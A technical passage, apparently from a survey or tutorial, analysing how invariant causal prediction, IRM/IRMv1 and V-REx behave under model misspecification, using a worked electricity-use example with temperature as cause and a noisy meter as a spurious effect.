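Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in Example 3 have to be "fine-tuned". The curves in the equations for X₂ and Y must have the same shape, and the noise variances must be in the right ratio. If η had a different variance from ε, the remainder R would be correlated with X₂ and the equation would no longer be exact.

The example builds on *Causal inference in partially linear structural equation models* (Rothenhäusler, Ernest and Bühlmann, 2016), which proves that in some models with both linear and nonlinear effects, one can reverse a linear causal arrow without changing the distribution of the data. Here the arrow from Y to X₂ is reversible. In the reversed model, X₂ equals X₁² plus noise of variance 1, and Y equals X₁ + 0.5X₂ plus noise of variance 0.25. This model matches the original model's distribution in each of the three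 environments, but in it X₂ is a cause of Y. An analyst who assumes that Y depends linearly on its causes must choose the reversed model, because only that model has a linear equation for Y. ICP's answer is therefore correct given its assumption of linearity. Without that assumption, one cannot tell from the data whether X₂ is a cause of Y, and only X₁ is a cause in both models.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the curved effects of one variable on two others have proportional second derivatives and cancel. They call it "arguably a degenerate scenario", since a curve can take infinitely many shapes. The curves in Example 3 also have proportional second derivatives. However, quadratic curves always meet this condition, because their second derivatives are constants, and many smooth curves are close to quadratic over a limited range of inputs. In such cases, the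 main coincidence needed is that the coefficients and noise variances balance.

Nor does the balance have to be exact in a finite sample. Let v be the variance of η, which was 0.5 above. In the regression on both inputs, the slope on X₁ in an environment where X₁ has mean μ is

$$1 + \mu\,\frac{v - 0.5}{1 + v}.$$

If v is 0.6, the three slopes are 1, 1.06 and 1.13. The largest ratio in the coefficient test is about 1.02, and the threshold at the 5% level with 1,000 cases per environment is about 1.12, so {X₁, X₂} would usually pass. {X₁} would still fail clearly, with a ratio of about 3.7. The test would need roughly 50,000 cases per environment to have an even chance of rejecting {X₁, X₂}. If v is 1, the ratio for {X₁, X₂} is about 1.23, and 1,000 cases per environment are usually enough to reject it.

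The defence is therefore strongest in very large samples, where any imperfection in the balance leads the test to reject every set. In small samples the test may also accept {X₁}, which keeps X₂ out of the output. X₂ is most likely to be wrongly included at intermediate sample sizes, where there is enough data to reject the true cause but not enough to reject the nearly linear equation that includes the effect.

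More varied environments also help. Patel proves that under two conditions on the environments, no invariant set contains an effect of Y. Example 3 must violate at least one of these conditions, since {X₁, X₂} is invariant and contains an effect of Y. None of the three cities in the example acts directly on X₂. If a fourth city cooled its transformers by two units, the intercept of the accepted equation would be 1 there, while it is 0 in the first three cities. The set {X₁, X₂} would then fail along with the other sets, and the output would be empty.

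Another remedy is to let the slopes differ between environments. Mey and Castro give each environment its own linear equation and require only that the residuals have the same distribution. They intended this for mechanisms that change, but they note that a local linear equation can also approximate a nonlinear system. If each environment also has its own intercept, this hypothesis gives the right answer in Example 3. The residual variance for {X₁} is 0.625 in all three environments, so both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and the output is X₁. But this works only because the lines fit equally badly in every environment. If the variance of X₁ were 1 in one of them, the residual variance there would be 1, and {X₁} would fail again.

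## Invariant risk minimization with linear predictors

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) balances accuracy against invariance instead of accepting or rejecting sets of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this should make it more tolerant of mild misspecification than methods built on hypothesis tests. They expect IRM to find an approximately invariant solution when the data follow an approximately invariant model. In the electricity example, this holds for linear predictors only when the curve is slight. With the curve used so far, the practical version of IRM selects a linear function of an effect of Y over any linear function of the cause.

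### The objective and the gradient penalty

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ and a final predictor w that acts on it. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the same final predictor to be optimal in each environment separately, given the features. If w can be any function and the loss is squared error, a representation satisfies the constraint exactly when the mean of Y given the features is the same in every environment where those features occur. In the electricity example, one can then use temperature itself as the representation and m as the final predictor, because m is optimal in every city, however hot.

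The constraint contains a separate optimization problem for each environment, which makes the objective very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore restrict w to linear functions. They prove that a linear predictor can be split into a linear representation and a common optimal w if and only if, in every environment, rescaling the whole predictor would not reduce its risk. It is then enough to fix w at the number 1 and penalize the slope of the risk at that point. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

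$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is E_e[f(X)(f(X) − Y)], so the penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,(f(X) - Y)\big] = 0 \quad \text{in every environment } e.$$

A more obvious penalty would measure how far apart the best coefficients are in different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this and found that the penalty jumps as the scale of a feature approaches zero, because the fitted coefficient grows to compensate. The gradient penalty is smooth, but it shrinks along with the predictions and is always zero for the predictor f = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues note this and expect the risk term to rule out such a predictor.

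*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) explains that a misspecified line's errors are still uncorrelated with the inputs in the environment where it was fitted, so the line can satisfy the condition there. The errors generally become correlated with the inputs when the inputs move to another part of the curve.

### A line in the cause against a line in an effect

Take the two cities with mean temperatures 0 and 1, and let S be the reading of a cheap electricity meter:

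$$Y = X + 0.5X^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad S = Y + \eta.$$

The meter noise η is independent of everything else and has variance 0.5 in the first city and 1 in the second. S is a spurious feature because it is an effect of electricity use and its accuracy varies between cities.

A least-squares line fitted to the pooled data, with equal shares from both cities, is 0.25 + 1.5X if it uses temperature and about 0.24 + 0.76S if it uses the meter. The errors of the temperature line are

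$$Y - f = 0.5(X - 0.5)^2 - 0.375 + \varepsilon,$$

which average zero in each city. The derivative in the penalty is therefore minus the covariance between f and these errors. That covariance is 0.75(μ − 0.5), so the derivative is 0.375 in the first city and −0.375 in the second.

For the meter line, the errors are (4/17)(Y − 1) − (13/17)η, and the derivatives are 0.165 and −0.165. The risks in the table use the full squared error, as in earlier sections, but the derivatives use half the squared error. The test city has the first city's climate and a very poor meter, with a noise variance of 10.

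| Predictor | Average risk in the two cities | Sum of squared derivatives | Risk in the test city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line in X | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.75 |
| Pooled line in S | 0.574 | 0.055 | 5.94 |
| X + 0.5X² | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The meter line has a lower risk and a lower penalty than the temperature line, so its IRMv1 objective is lower for every λ. In the test city, however, its risk is about eight times that of the temperature line. If the class also includes X², the causal predictor has a lower risk and a lower penalty than either line.

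The meter line has a small penalty because two changes nearly offset each other. The noisier meter in the second city lowers the slope of Y on S, but the greater variation in electricity use there raises it. The relation between Y and S has changed, but its slope is nearly the same in the two cities, at 0.69 and 0.72. The slope of Y on X doubles, even though the mechanism linking X to Y is the same.

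This comparison covers only lines in a single input, but a linear method given both inputs could also use both. The pooled regression on both is 0.125 + 0.75X + 0.5S. Its average risk is 0.375, its squared derivatives sum to 0.031, and its risk in the test city is about 2.7. It does better than both single-input lines in training and falls between them in the test. The single-input comparison does not show which combination IRMv1 would choose, which depends on λ.

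### Why a larger penalty does not help

The pooled lines minimize the objective only when λ is zero. For larger λ, a less accurate line can have a lower objective because its penalty is smaller. But among all lines in X with an average risk below 1, the smallest sum of squared derivatives is about 0.18, more than three times that of the pooled line in S. Once λ exceeds about 14 (with half the squared error as the loss, summed over the two cities), a predictor close to zero has a lower objective than any of these lines in X. The best line in S remains useful until λ is about 75.

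The geometry explains the collapse. For a line f = a + bX, the two conditions are

$$a^2 + 0.5b^2 = 0.25a + 0.5b,$$
$$a^2 + 2ab + 1.5b^2 = 1.75a + 2.75b.$$

Each equation describes an ellipse in the plane of intercepts and slopes, which passes through the origin, where the predictor is zero, and through the best line for its own city. The two ellipses meet at only one other point, close to the origin, which corresponds to the line f = −0.059 + 0.038X. This line has an average risk of 3.43, compared with 3.44 for predicting zero everywhere. Adding the third city, with mean temperature 2, leaves only the zero predictor, because that city's ellipse does not pass through the second point.

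Enforcing the condition exactly would not produce a useful line in S either, because the only solutions in S are zero and roughly −0.13 + 0.04S. The meter line is selected at moderate values of λ because it comes closer to satisfying the condition while still predicting well.

The same calculation can test the claim that IRM tolerates mild misspecification. If the coefficient on X² is c instead of 0.5, the two ellipses still cross near the true relation when c is below about 0.04, so a good line satisfies both conditions exactly. Above that value the crossing disappears, and only the zero predictor and one weak line satisfy both conditions, even though the best slopes in the two cities differ by only about 0.08 at the threshold. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates more curvature. At c = 0.05, the squared derivatives of the pooled line sum to only 0.0014, so even a λ of 100 adds just 0.14 to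 its objective. The claim is therefore reasonable for a slight curve and a moderate penalty, but not for the exact constraint.

Sampling error can have the same effect as curvature. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) changed the parameters of three environments by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. The exact linear version of IRM found the invariant predictor with the original parameters, but returned the zero predictor after the change. Kamath and colleagues also say there is no known principled way to choose λ, so it is hard to avoid the range where useful predictors collapse.

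Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse how the solution changes as λ increases. Consider a predictor βX with no intercept. With half the squared error, its penalty in environment e is

$$\beta^2\big(q_e\beta - c_e\big)^2, \qquad q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X^2], \quad c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY].$$

This penalty is zero at β = 0 and at the environment's own best coefficient, c_e/q_e, with a hump in between. If the best coefficients differ across environments, only β = 0 makes the penalty zero in all of them, and the hump means that the solution may jump to 0 instead of shrinking steadily. Wang and colleagues predict "sharp drops" for IRM at large λ, and they find them in their simulations. They do not consider misspecified models, but misspecification can make the best coefficients differ. Small samples also did so in their simulations of several invariance methods,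 which began to suppress stable features at a lower λ with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192.

### Extra solutions and missing solutions

Kamath and colleagues describe a failure of IRMv1 with a different cause. They leave the representation unrestricted, so the causal predictor is always available, and restrict only the final predictor w, which must be linear. This weakens the invariance constraint, which rules out only improvements that come from a linear w. Some predictors therefore satisfy the constraint even though the mean of Y given their output changes between environments. In the electricity example, by contrast, the restriction applies to the whole predictor, and the causal solution is missing from the class.

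Their example predicts an outcome Y from two bits, X₁ and X₂. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ equals Y except that it flips with probability α, which is the same in every environment. X₂ also equals Y except that it flips with probability β, which varies between environments. This is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a colour that predicts its label. X₁ corresponds to the digit and X₂ to the colour.

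Kamath and colleagues set α to 0.1 and trained on environments with β of 0.2 and 0.25. In the test environment β was 0.9, so X₂ usually had the opposite sign from the label. The losses are half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction when both bits are 1 | Prediction when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
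| IRM with linear w | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Ordinary training here means minimizing the average risk over the training environments. All three predictors give the same sign for every input, so they differ only in confidence. The linear form relies on X₂ even more than ordinary training does. As λ increases, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ordinary solution to the linear form's solution, which is worse.

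This predictor satisfies the linear form because two errors cancel. When both bits are 1, its prediction of 0.956 is too high, since the true mean of Y is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. When only X₁ is 1, its prediction of 0.294 is too low, since the true means are 0.385 and 0.5. Weighted by frequency and by the size of the prediction, the errors sum to zero in each environment, which is all the condition E_e[f(f − Y)] = 0 requires. The predictor would fail full IRM because the mean of Y for a given prediction differs between environments.

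Neither more data nor more environments of this kind would help. For a fixed predictor, the condition is linear in β, so if it holds at two values of β, it holds at all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that the linear form yields the same predictor no matter how many environments with β below 0.28 they add.

The failure depends on how reliable the stable feature is. In the original Colored MNIST, α is 0.25, and the linear form finds the invariant predictor. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that under squared error the failure can occur when α is below 0.1464, which means the stable feature is highly reliable. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits. With the original settings, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the test data. With the failure-case settings, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory predicted that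 IRMv1 would do worse.

The choice of loss can also weaken the criterion. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example with 0–1 loss, which counts only whether a classification is right. In this example, IRM accepts a representation because the best classifier is the same in all training environments, even though the distribution of Y given the representation differs across them.

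These failures need different remedies. A richer final predictor would exclude Kamath and colleagues' extra solution, since it is not a solution of full IRM. For the electricity lines, the features have to let the model express the curve. If Φ can only be a linear function of X, a quadratic w would be enough, because w could then equal m.

### When the class contains the true mean

If the class contains m and only the causal inputs shift, IRM does not have this problem, but it also has little advantage over ordinary training. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how much data the two methods need. They consider a finite class H of predictors and assume that the mean of Y given all the inputs is the same in every environment. Ordinary training comes within ν of the lowest possible risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of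 samples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

Their version of IRM, which allows the penalty to be as large as ε, has the same guarantee if the number exceeds

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|H|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

L and L′ bound the loss and its derivative. For a large class, the first term dominates, and the two requirements differ only in a constant, which is 4 in one and 2 in the other. Both methods approach m as the data grow. In a version of Colored MNIST with covariate shift, Ahuja and colleagues found that neither method did clearly better. IRM did much better in three other versions, in which colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both.

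The proposition assumes that m belongs to H. Since m satisfies the gradient condition in every environment, it meets IRM's constraint, and no other predictor has a lower risk. Without this assumption, the equivalence can fail badly, even under the kind of shift the proposition covers. The electricity example has such a shift. With temperature as the only input, ordinary training finds the line 0.25 + 1.5X, with a risk of 0.75, while the exact linear form of IRM finds a predictor close to zero, with a risk of 3.43.

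Ahuja and colleagues also treat polynomial mechanisms when spurious features are present. If the class includes the right polynomial terms, IRM can come close to the causal predictor. Correcting the class this way requires more environments, however, because each added coefficient gives the method another way to satisfy the conditions. The number needed grows in proportion to n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p.

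The electricity example shows this on a small scale. Suppose the class includes X² and the method can also put weight on the meter reading S. One can add a small positive weight on S to the causal predictor and adjust the intercept and the coefficients on X and X² to compensate. With three coefficients and only two conditions, both conditions can still hold. The risk falls because S carries information about the noise in Y. With two cities, even the exact linear form of IRM would therefore select some predictor that uses S over the causal one.

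Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a related result for classification with a correctly specified linear model. If there are no more training environments than non-invariant features, some linear predictor that uses only the non-invariant features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. Much of the later work on IRM concerns this kind of failure. For example, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 overfits to a limited set of training environments, and proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond them.

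Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, also point out that IRM is not generally guaranteed to find the causes, even in linear settings. Their method looks for sets of inputs with the same least-squares coefficients and the same risk in every environment. The true causes meet this requirement if Y is linear in them, but temperature would not meet it in the electricity example, because its slope is 1 in one city and 2 in the other. The paper also describes an extension to nonlinear additive models, in which each input contributes its own curve to the mean of Y.

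### Whether larger shifts help

Researchers usually want training environments to differ as much as possible. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large shifts can make even ordinary training behave like an invariance method. They prove an upper bound on the share of environments in which an estimated predictor differs noticeably from the true labelling function. Within a permitted range, the bound falls as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between environments grows.

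Each of their results assumes a correct class in some form. The first result, that pooled least squares recovers an invariant predictor, assumes that the causal relation is linear. The main bound assumes that in every environment some function in the class gives Y exactly. A second bound allows noisy binary labels but still assumes that the class contains the best classifier for each environment. None of these assumptions holds for straight lines fitted to the electricity data.

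Zheng and Teng's experiments also change more than the size of the shift. In one, they trained models on two Colored MNIST environments, in which colour disagreed with the label 10% and 20% of the time. Ordinary training gave 28.3% accuracy in a test environment where colour disagreed 90% of the time. When they raised the 20% to 50%, test accuracy rose to 49.5%. This moved the environments further apart, but it also made colour useless in one of them, and so less useful to any method trained on both. Their regression example also changes how useful the spurious feature is. If the outcome has noise variance b and the spurious feature adds noise of variance c, least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of about b/(b + c). This weight is small whenever c is large, even if c is the same in every environment.

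A larger shift in the causal inputs increases both the risk and the penalty of a misspecified line. If the second city's mean temperature is 2 instead of 1, the pooled line in X becomes 0.25 + 2X. Its average risk rises from 0.75 to 1.125, and its penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives, rises from 0.281 to 2. The causal predictor X + 0.5X² still has a risk of 0.5 and a penalty of zero, however far apart the two cities' mean temperatures are.

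## Penalties that equalize risk across environments

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) compares only risks, not coefficients or gradients. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues define its objective as

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

When β is zero, this is ordinary training. As β grows, training pushes the risks in all environments closer to equal, even if this raises the risk in the environment where it was lowest.

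The argument for equal risks starts from the fact that risk is an average over cases, so the risk in a mixture of two environments is the same mixture of their risks. Krueger and colleagues extend this to negative weights. For example, twice the second environment minus the first is an environment that lies as far beyond the second as the second lies beyond the first. A predictor with equal risks in the first two environments has the same risk in this one. Equal risks therefore protect against larger versions of the shifts already in the training data.

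### Noise plus misfit

For a predictor f that uses only the causal inputs, the risk in environment e is the noise variance plus the approximation error, E_e[(m(X) − f(X))²]. If the noise variance is the same at every input and in every environment, only the approximation error can make the risks differ. V-REx penalizes the variance of the total risk across environments without separating these two terms, so a causal predictor that fits badly in one environment can get the same penalty as a predictor that relies on an unstable spurious feature.

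Unequal noise has the same effect even when the model class is correct. Wong and colleagues built an idealized Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others and the mix of digits differs between environments. V-REx penalized the predictor that uses the digit more (0.0011) than the one that uses the colour (0.0004). The examples below keep the noise variance at 0.5 so that misfit is the only cause of the problem.

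### A city with more variable weather

Suppose two cities each have a mean temperature of 0 and the usual relation between temperature X and electricity use Y, Y = X + 0.5X² + ε. The variance of X is 0.5 in the first city and 1.5 in the second. The meter reading is S = Y + η, where the noise η has variance 1 in the first city and 0.5 in the second.

The least-squares line in X for the pooled data is 0.5 + X. It leaves a gap of 0.5X² − 0.5, and for normal inputs with mean zero and variance σ² the expected square of this gap is

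$$0.25\,(3\sigma^4 - 2\sigma^2 + 1),$$

which is 0.19 in the first city and 1.19 in the second. Adding the noise gives the risks in the table.

| Predictor | Risk in the first city | Risk in the second city | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + X | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.13 + 0.74S | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| X + 0.5X² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The meter line has a lower average risk and a lower penalty than the temperature line, so V-REx ranks it higher at every β. Once X² is added to the class, the causal predictor has a lower average risk and a lower penalty than either line. Among these three predictors, V-REx therefore selects the spurious meter line only when the class is too small to include the causal predictor. That choice would do harm in a city with the first city's climate and a meter noise variance of 10, where the meter line has a risk of 5.6 and the temperature line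 still has a risk of 0.69.

### Shifts that change slopes and shifts that change errors

In this example, the best line has slope 1 in both cities, and only its intercept differs. In the example used for IRM, the best slope doubled when the mean temperature moved from 0 to 1, but the pooled line, 0.25 + 1.5X, has a risk of exactly 0.75 in both cities. The two objectives rank the pooled lines in opposite ways in the two examples.

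| What changes in X | Pooled line in | Risks in the two cities | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0 to 1 | X | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Mean, 0 to 1 | S | 0.39 and 0.76 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| Variance, 0.5 to 1.5 | X | 0.69 and 1.69 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Variance, 0.5 to 1.5 | S | 0.63 and 0.49 | 0.260 | 0.005 |

When the mean shifts, the meter line has a lower IRMv1 objective than the temperature line at every λ, but the temperature line has the lower V-REx objective once β exceeds about 10. When the variance shifts, the meter line has the lower V-REx objective at every β, but the temperature line has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 2.7. In each example, a pooled line in both inputs would again have a lower average risk than either of these lines.

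The two penalties average different quantities. For a predictor of the causal input, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the average of the prediction times the gap m − f, while V-REx depends on the average squared gap. In the mean-shift example, the average squared gap is the same in both cities, for the same reason that ICP's residual test did not detect the change. But the gap is negatively correlated with the prediction in the first city and positively correlated with it in the second. When the variance rises instead, cold and hot days become more common by the same amount and the slope does not change, but more days fall at the ends of the curve, where the line fits worst.

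So for a quadratic curve and normal inputs, a shift in the mean changes the slope of the best line but not its risk, and a shift in the variance changes the risk but not the slope. Most other curves and shifts change both. The pooled line's equal risks of 0.75 also depend on having only two cities, with equal variance. With a third city at a mean of 2, the pooled line has risks of 1.15, 0.74 and 1.15.

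A stricter version of the criterion would expose the misfit in a single city. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) create artificial environments by weighting cases according to their predicted values, and require equal risk in all of them. This amounts to requiring the same mean squared error at every level of the prediction. No sloping line in X can meet that requirement here, because its mean squared error is 0.5 plus the squared gap, which varies along the curve. Yang and colleagues also show that when the causal model is wrong, their method selects the function with the lowest risk among those that meet the requirement. That result assumes that at least one function in the class meets it, so it does not apply to the class of sloping lines in X.

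### The case for sensitivity to covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues regard V-REx's response to covariate shift as an advantage. They expect no benefit from IRM when only the inputs shift, but a model with little capacity still can't fit every input well. Ordinary training fits common inputs better than rare ones, which may be common in the next environment. Equalizing the risks moves capacity towards the inputs that the model fits badly.

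This argument applies specifically to misspecified models. According to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the interaction between covariate shift and misspecification is not yet well understood.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate their view with a model that guesses whether an input is costly or cheap. It guesses "cheap" with the same probability p for every input. Calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss u, calling a costly input cheap incurs a loss v, and a share q of the inputs is costly. The expected loss is

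$$R_q(p) = (1-p)(1-q)\,u + p\,q\,v.$$

When p = u/(u + v), the loss is uv/(u + v) for every q. This is the only p that gives equal risks in two environments with different shares of costly inputs, and it also minimizes the worst loss over all possible shares.

Suppose u is 1, v is 4, and costly inputs make up 5% of one environment and 10% of the other. A model trained the ordinary way always guesses "cheap" and has losses of 0.2 and 0.4. The equal-risk model guesses "cheap" a fifth of the time and has a loss of 0.8 in both environments, which is two to four times as large. In exchange, it protects against a shift in the share of costly inputs. If that share later rises to 90%, the equal-risk model's loss is still 0.8, while the ordinary model's is 3.6.

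The same trade appears when V-REx can choose only lines in X for the two cities that differ in variance. Its slope stays at 1, and its intercept is

$$\frac{4 + 1.5\beta}{8 + \beta},$$

which moves from 0.5 towards 1.5 as β increases. The last column of the next table is a third city whose temperature density is twice the second city's minus the first's. This combination is never negative here, so it describes a possible climate, with a variance of 2.5.

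| What the choice minimizes | Predictor | First city | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.5 + X | 0.69 | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| Worst training risk | 0.75 + X | 0.88 | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| Risk, if equal in both training cities | 1.5 + X | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Average risk, with X² in the class | X + 0.5X² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equal-risk line is the best of the three lines in the third city, as Krueger and colleagues would predict. But it overpredicts electricity use in the training cities, by an average of 1.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Raising the intercept above 0.75 increases the risk in both training cities. A straight line has no spare capacity for fitting the extreme days better, so V-REx can equalize the risks only by worsening the fit where it was good.

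Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not distinguish between underfitting and inherent noise" and can therefore force a model to predict equally badly everywhere. Putting extra weight on rare inputs that the model fits poorly is worthwhile if the model can fit them better, but it does not improve predictions there if the errors come from noise or from a curve that no model in the class can follow.

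Their experiments support a narrower claim than the argument about low-capacity models. They trained neural networks on three versions of Colored MNIST in which the environments differed in the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour, as well as in the link between colour and label. V-REx beat IRM in all three. They also tried 340 random settings of the training parameters at each level of imbalance. At some severe levels, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three versions. These low success rates suggest that V-REx needs careful tuning too. Because the networks could represent the digits well, the comparison provides little evidence about models that are too simple.

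V-REx also did better than IRM and ordinary training on two simulated robot-control tasks with added spurious features. But on four standard image benchmarks, its accuracy was within a percentage point of ordinary training's. V-REx scored 85.8% against 85.7% on one benchmark and 66.7% against 67.5% on another.

### When equal risks identify the causes

The proofs that equal risks recover the causal predictor all rule out misfit. One theorem by Krueger and colleagues assumes that the relations and the predictor are both linear. It also requires three environments for every input, each fixing that input at a different value. Their more general theorem covers nonlinear mechanisms but places no restriction on the predictor and requires equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs.

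*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) weakens the conditions on the environments. It proves that, among predictors with equal risk across environments, the causal predictor alone has the lowest risk. The proof assumes that the mechanism and the predictor class are linear, that the causal predictor has equal risk across environments, and that a system of equations built from the input covariances has a unique solution. The last assumption requires the environments to differ in enough ways.

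The two cities do not meet this condition, even if the class includes X². V-REx can then select a predictor that puts a weight of 2/7 on the meter and has a coefficient on X that is wrong by about 0.2. The meter is noisier in the first city, while the error in the coefficient adds more risk in the second, where temperatures vary more. These differences cancel, leaving a risk of 0.36 in both cities, compared with 0.5 for the causal predictor. A richer class therefore corrects the ranking of the three predictors in the first table, but it does not by itself make V-REx select the causal predictor.

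Adding a third city with the first city's climate and the second city's meter would close this loophole. It differs from the first city only in meter noise, so the two cities' risks can be equal only if the weight on S is zero. If the model class includes X², the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk is then the causal one. If the class contains only straight lines, that predictor is 1.5 + X, which uses only the cause but has a risk of 2.19. Varied environments can therefore remove the spurious feature and still leave a model that badly distorts the mechanism.

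### Finding causes or limiting the worst loss

If m is in the class and the noise is constant, the two aims agree, because m has the same risk in every environment and no intervention on the inputs can increase that risk. They disagree when the class is too small to contain m.

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) penalize a predictor according to how the risk difference between two environments responds to its coefficients. They prove a bound on its risk in new environments whose second moments (the averages of squares and products of the variables) stay within a range set by the training data. The bound doesn't require a causal model or a linear relation, but interpreting the coefficients causally requires further assumptions, including that the mean of Y is the same linear function of its causes in every environment.

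In one simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, a hidden variable affects both the cause and Y, and the second environment also shifts Y directly. As the penalty grows, the coefficients approach 0.44 on the cause and −0.92 on an effect of Y, although the causal values are 1 and 0. Berarducci and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because the predictor is meant to be stable under shifts like those in the data. However, an analyst who used it to predict the effect of changing the cause would get the wrong answer.

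For limiting the worst loss, the variance of the risks is useful but incomplete. *ProME* (2026) gives a bound for K environments:

$$\max_e R^e(f) \le \bar R(f) + \sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)},$$

where R̄ is the average risk. For two environments this holds with equality, as with the pooled temperature line, where 1.19 + 0.5 = 1.69. A smaller variance lowers the worst risk only if the average does not rise to compensate. For the equal-risk line the variance is zero, but the average has risen to 2.19.

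Minimizing the worst risk may be the wrong goal if some environments are harder than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the worst regret, which is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk that any member of the class achieves in that environment. In their example, the outcome is always 0.1 in one environment and is 0 or 1 with equal chance in another, and the predictor must predict either 0.3 in both or 0.6 in both. Minimizing the worst risk selects 0.6 because its risk in the noisy environment is slightly lower, at 0.26 against 0.29. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, which is much closer to the constant outcome of 0.1 in the other environment. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case where minimizing the worst risk leads to the better choice, so they do not claim that regret is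 always preferable.

In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position by separating noise from approximation error. They argue that a method should limit the worst distance from the true conditional mean, since noise does not reflect how well a model has learned. If the model class does not contain that mean, they subtract the distance of the best predictor in the class for each environment. For squared error, this gives the same objective as regret.

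Regret removes both the noise and the misfit that no line can avoid. Among lines in X, the pooled line 0.5 + X has a regret of 0.0625 in each of the two cities that differ in variance, although its risks differ by 1. A penalty on unequal regrets would therefore not affect it. But this result depends on which predictors are used to compute regret. If the class also allows lines in S, the best line in each city uses the meter, and the regrets of the temperature line become 0.16 and 1.26. Regret therefore corrects for a hard environment but gives no reason to prefer a cause to an effect as a predictor.

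Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, question whether it makes sense to plan for the worst case, since nobody expects an adversary to choose the next environment. They study a repeated game in which a learner encounters environments one at a time and updates its predictor after each. In this game, ordinary training, in some cases with added noise, achieves the best possible guarantee on cumulative regret. The result is useful to an analyst who can retrain as new cities arrive, but less useful to one who must commit to one predictor now and faces a large loss if the next city is unusual.

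For that second analyst, V-REx's sensitivity to covariate shift can be worth its drawbacks, provided the next shift resembles those in the training data and the model can improve where it does badly. The same sensitivity is a problem for an analyst looking for causes, because a difference in risk may arise only from applying a straight-line model to a wider range of temperatures.

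## Replacing the linear test with a flexible one

The most direct repair is a predictor class large enough to contain m. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* applies this idea to ICP by dropping the linear equation from the hypothesis. For a set S of inputs, the new hypothesis is that the outcome Y is independent of the environment label E given those inputs:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S.$$

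The rest of ICP stays the same, but a test without a formula for m has to estimate m from the data, and that causes new problems.

### Two tests without a straight line

The invariant residual distribution test replaces the pooled line in linear ICP's residual test with a flexible model. The model can be a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one smooth curve per input. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare the residuals between environments with either a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, or a Wilcoxon test for location together with Levene's test for spread. They multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons and reject S if the result is below the chosen level.

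This test avoids the false claim about transformer temperature. Outdoor temperature now passes on its own, which keeps transformer temperature out of the output.

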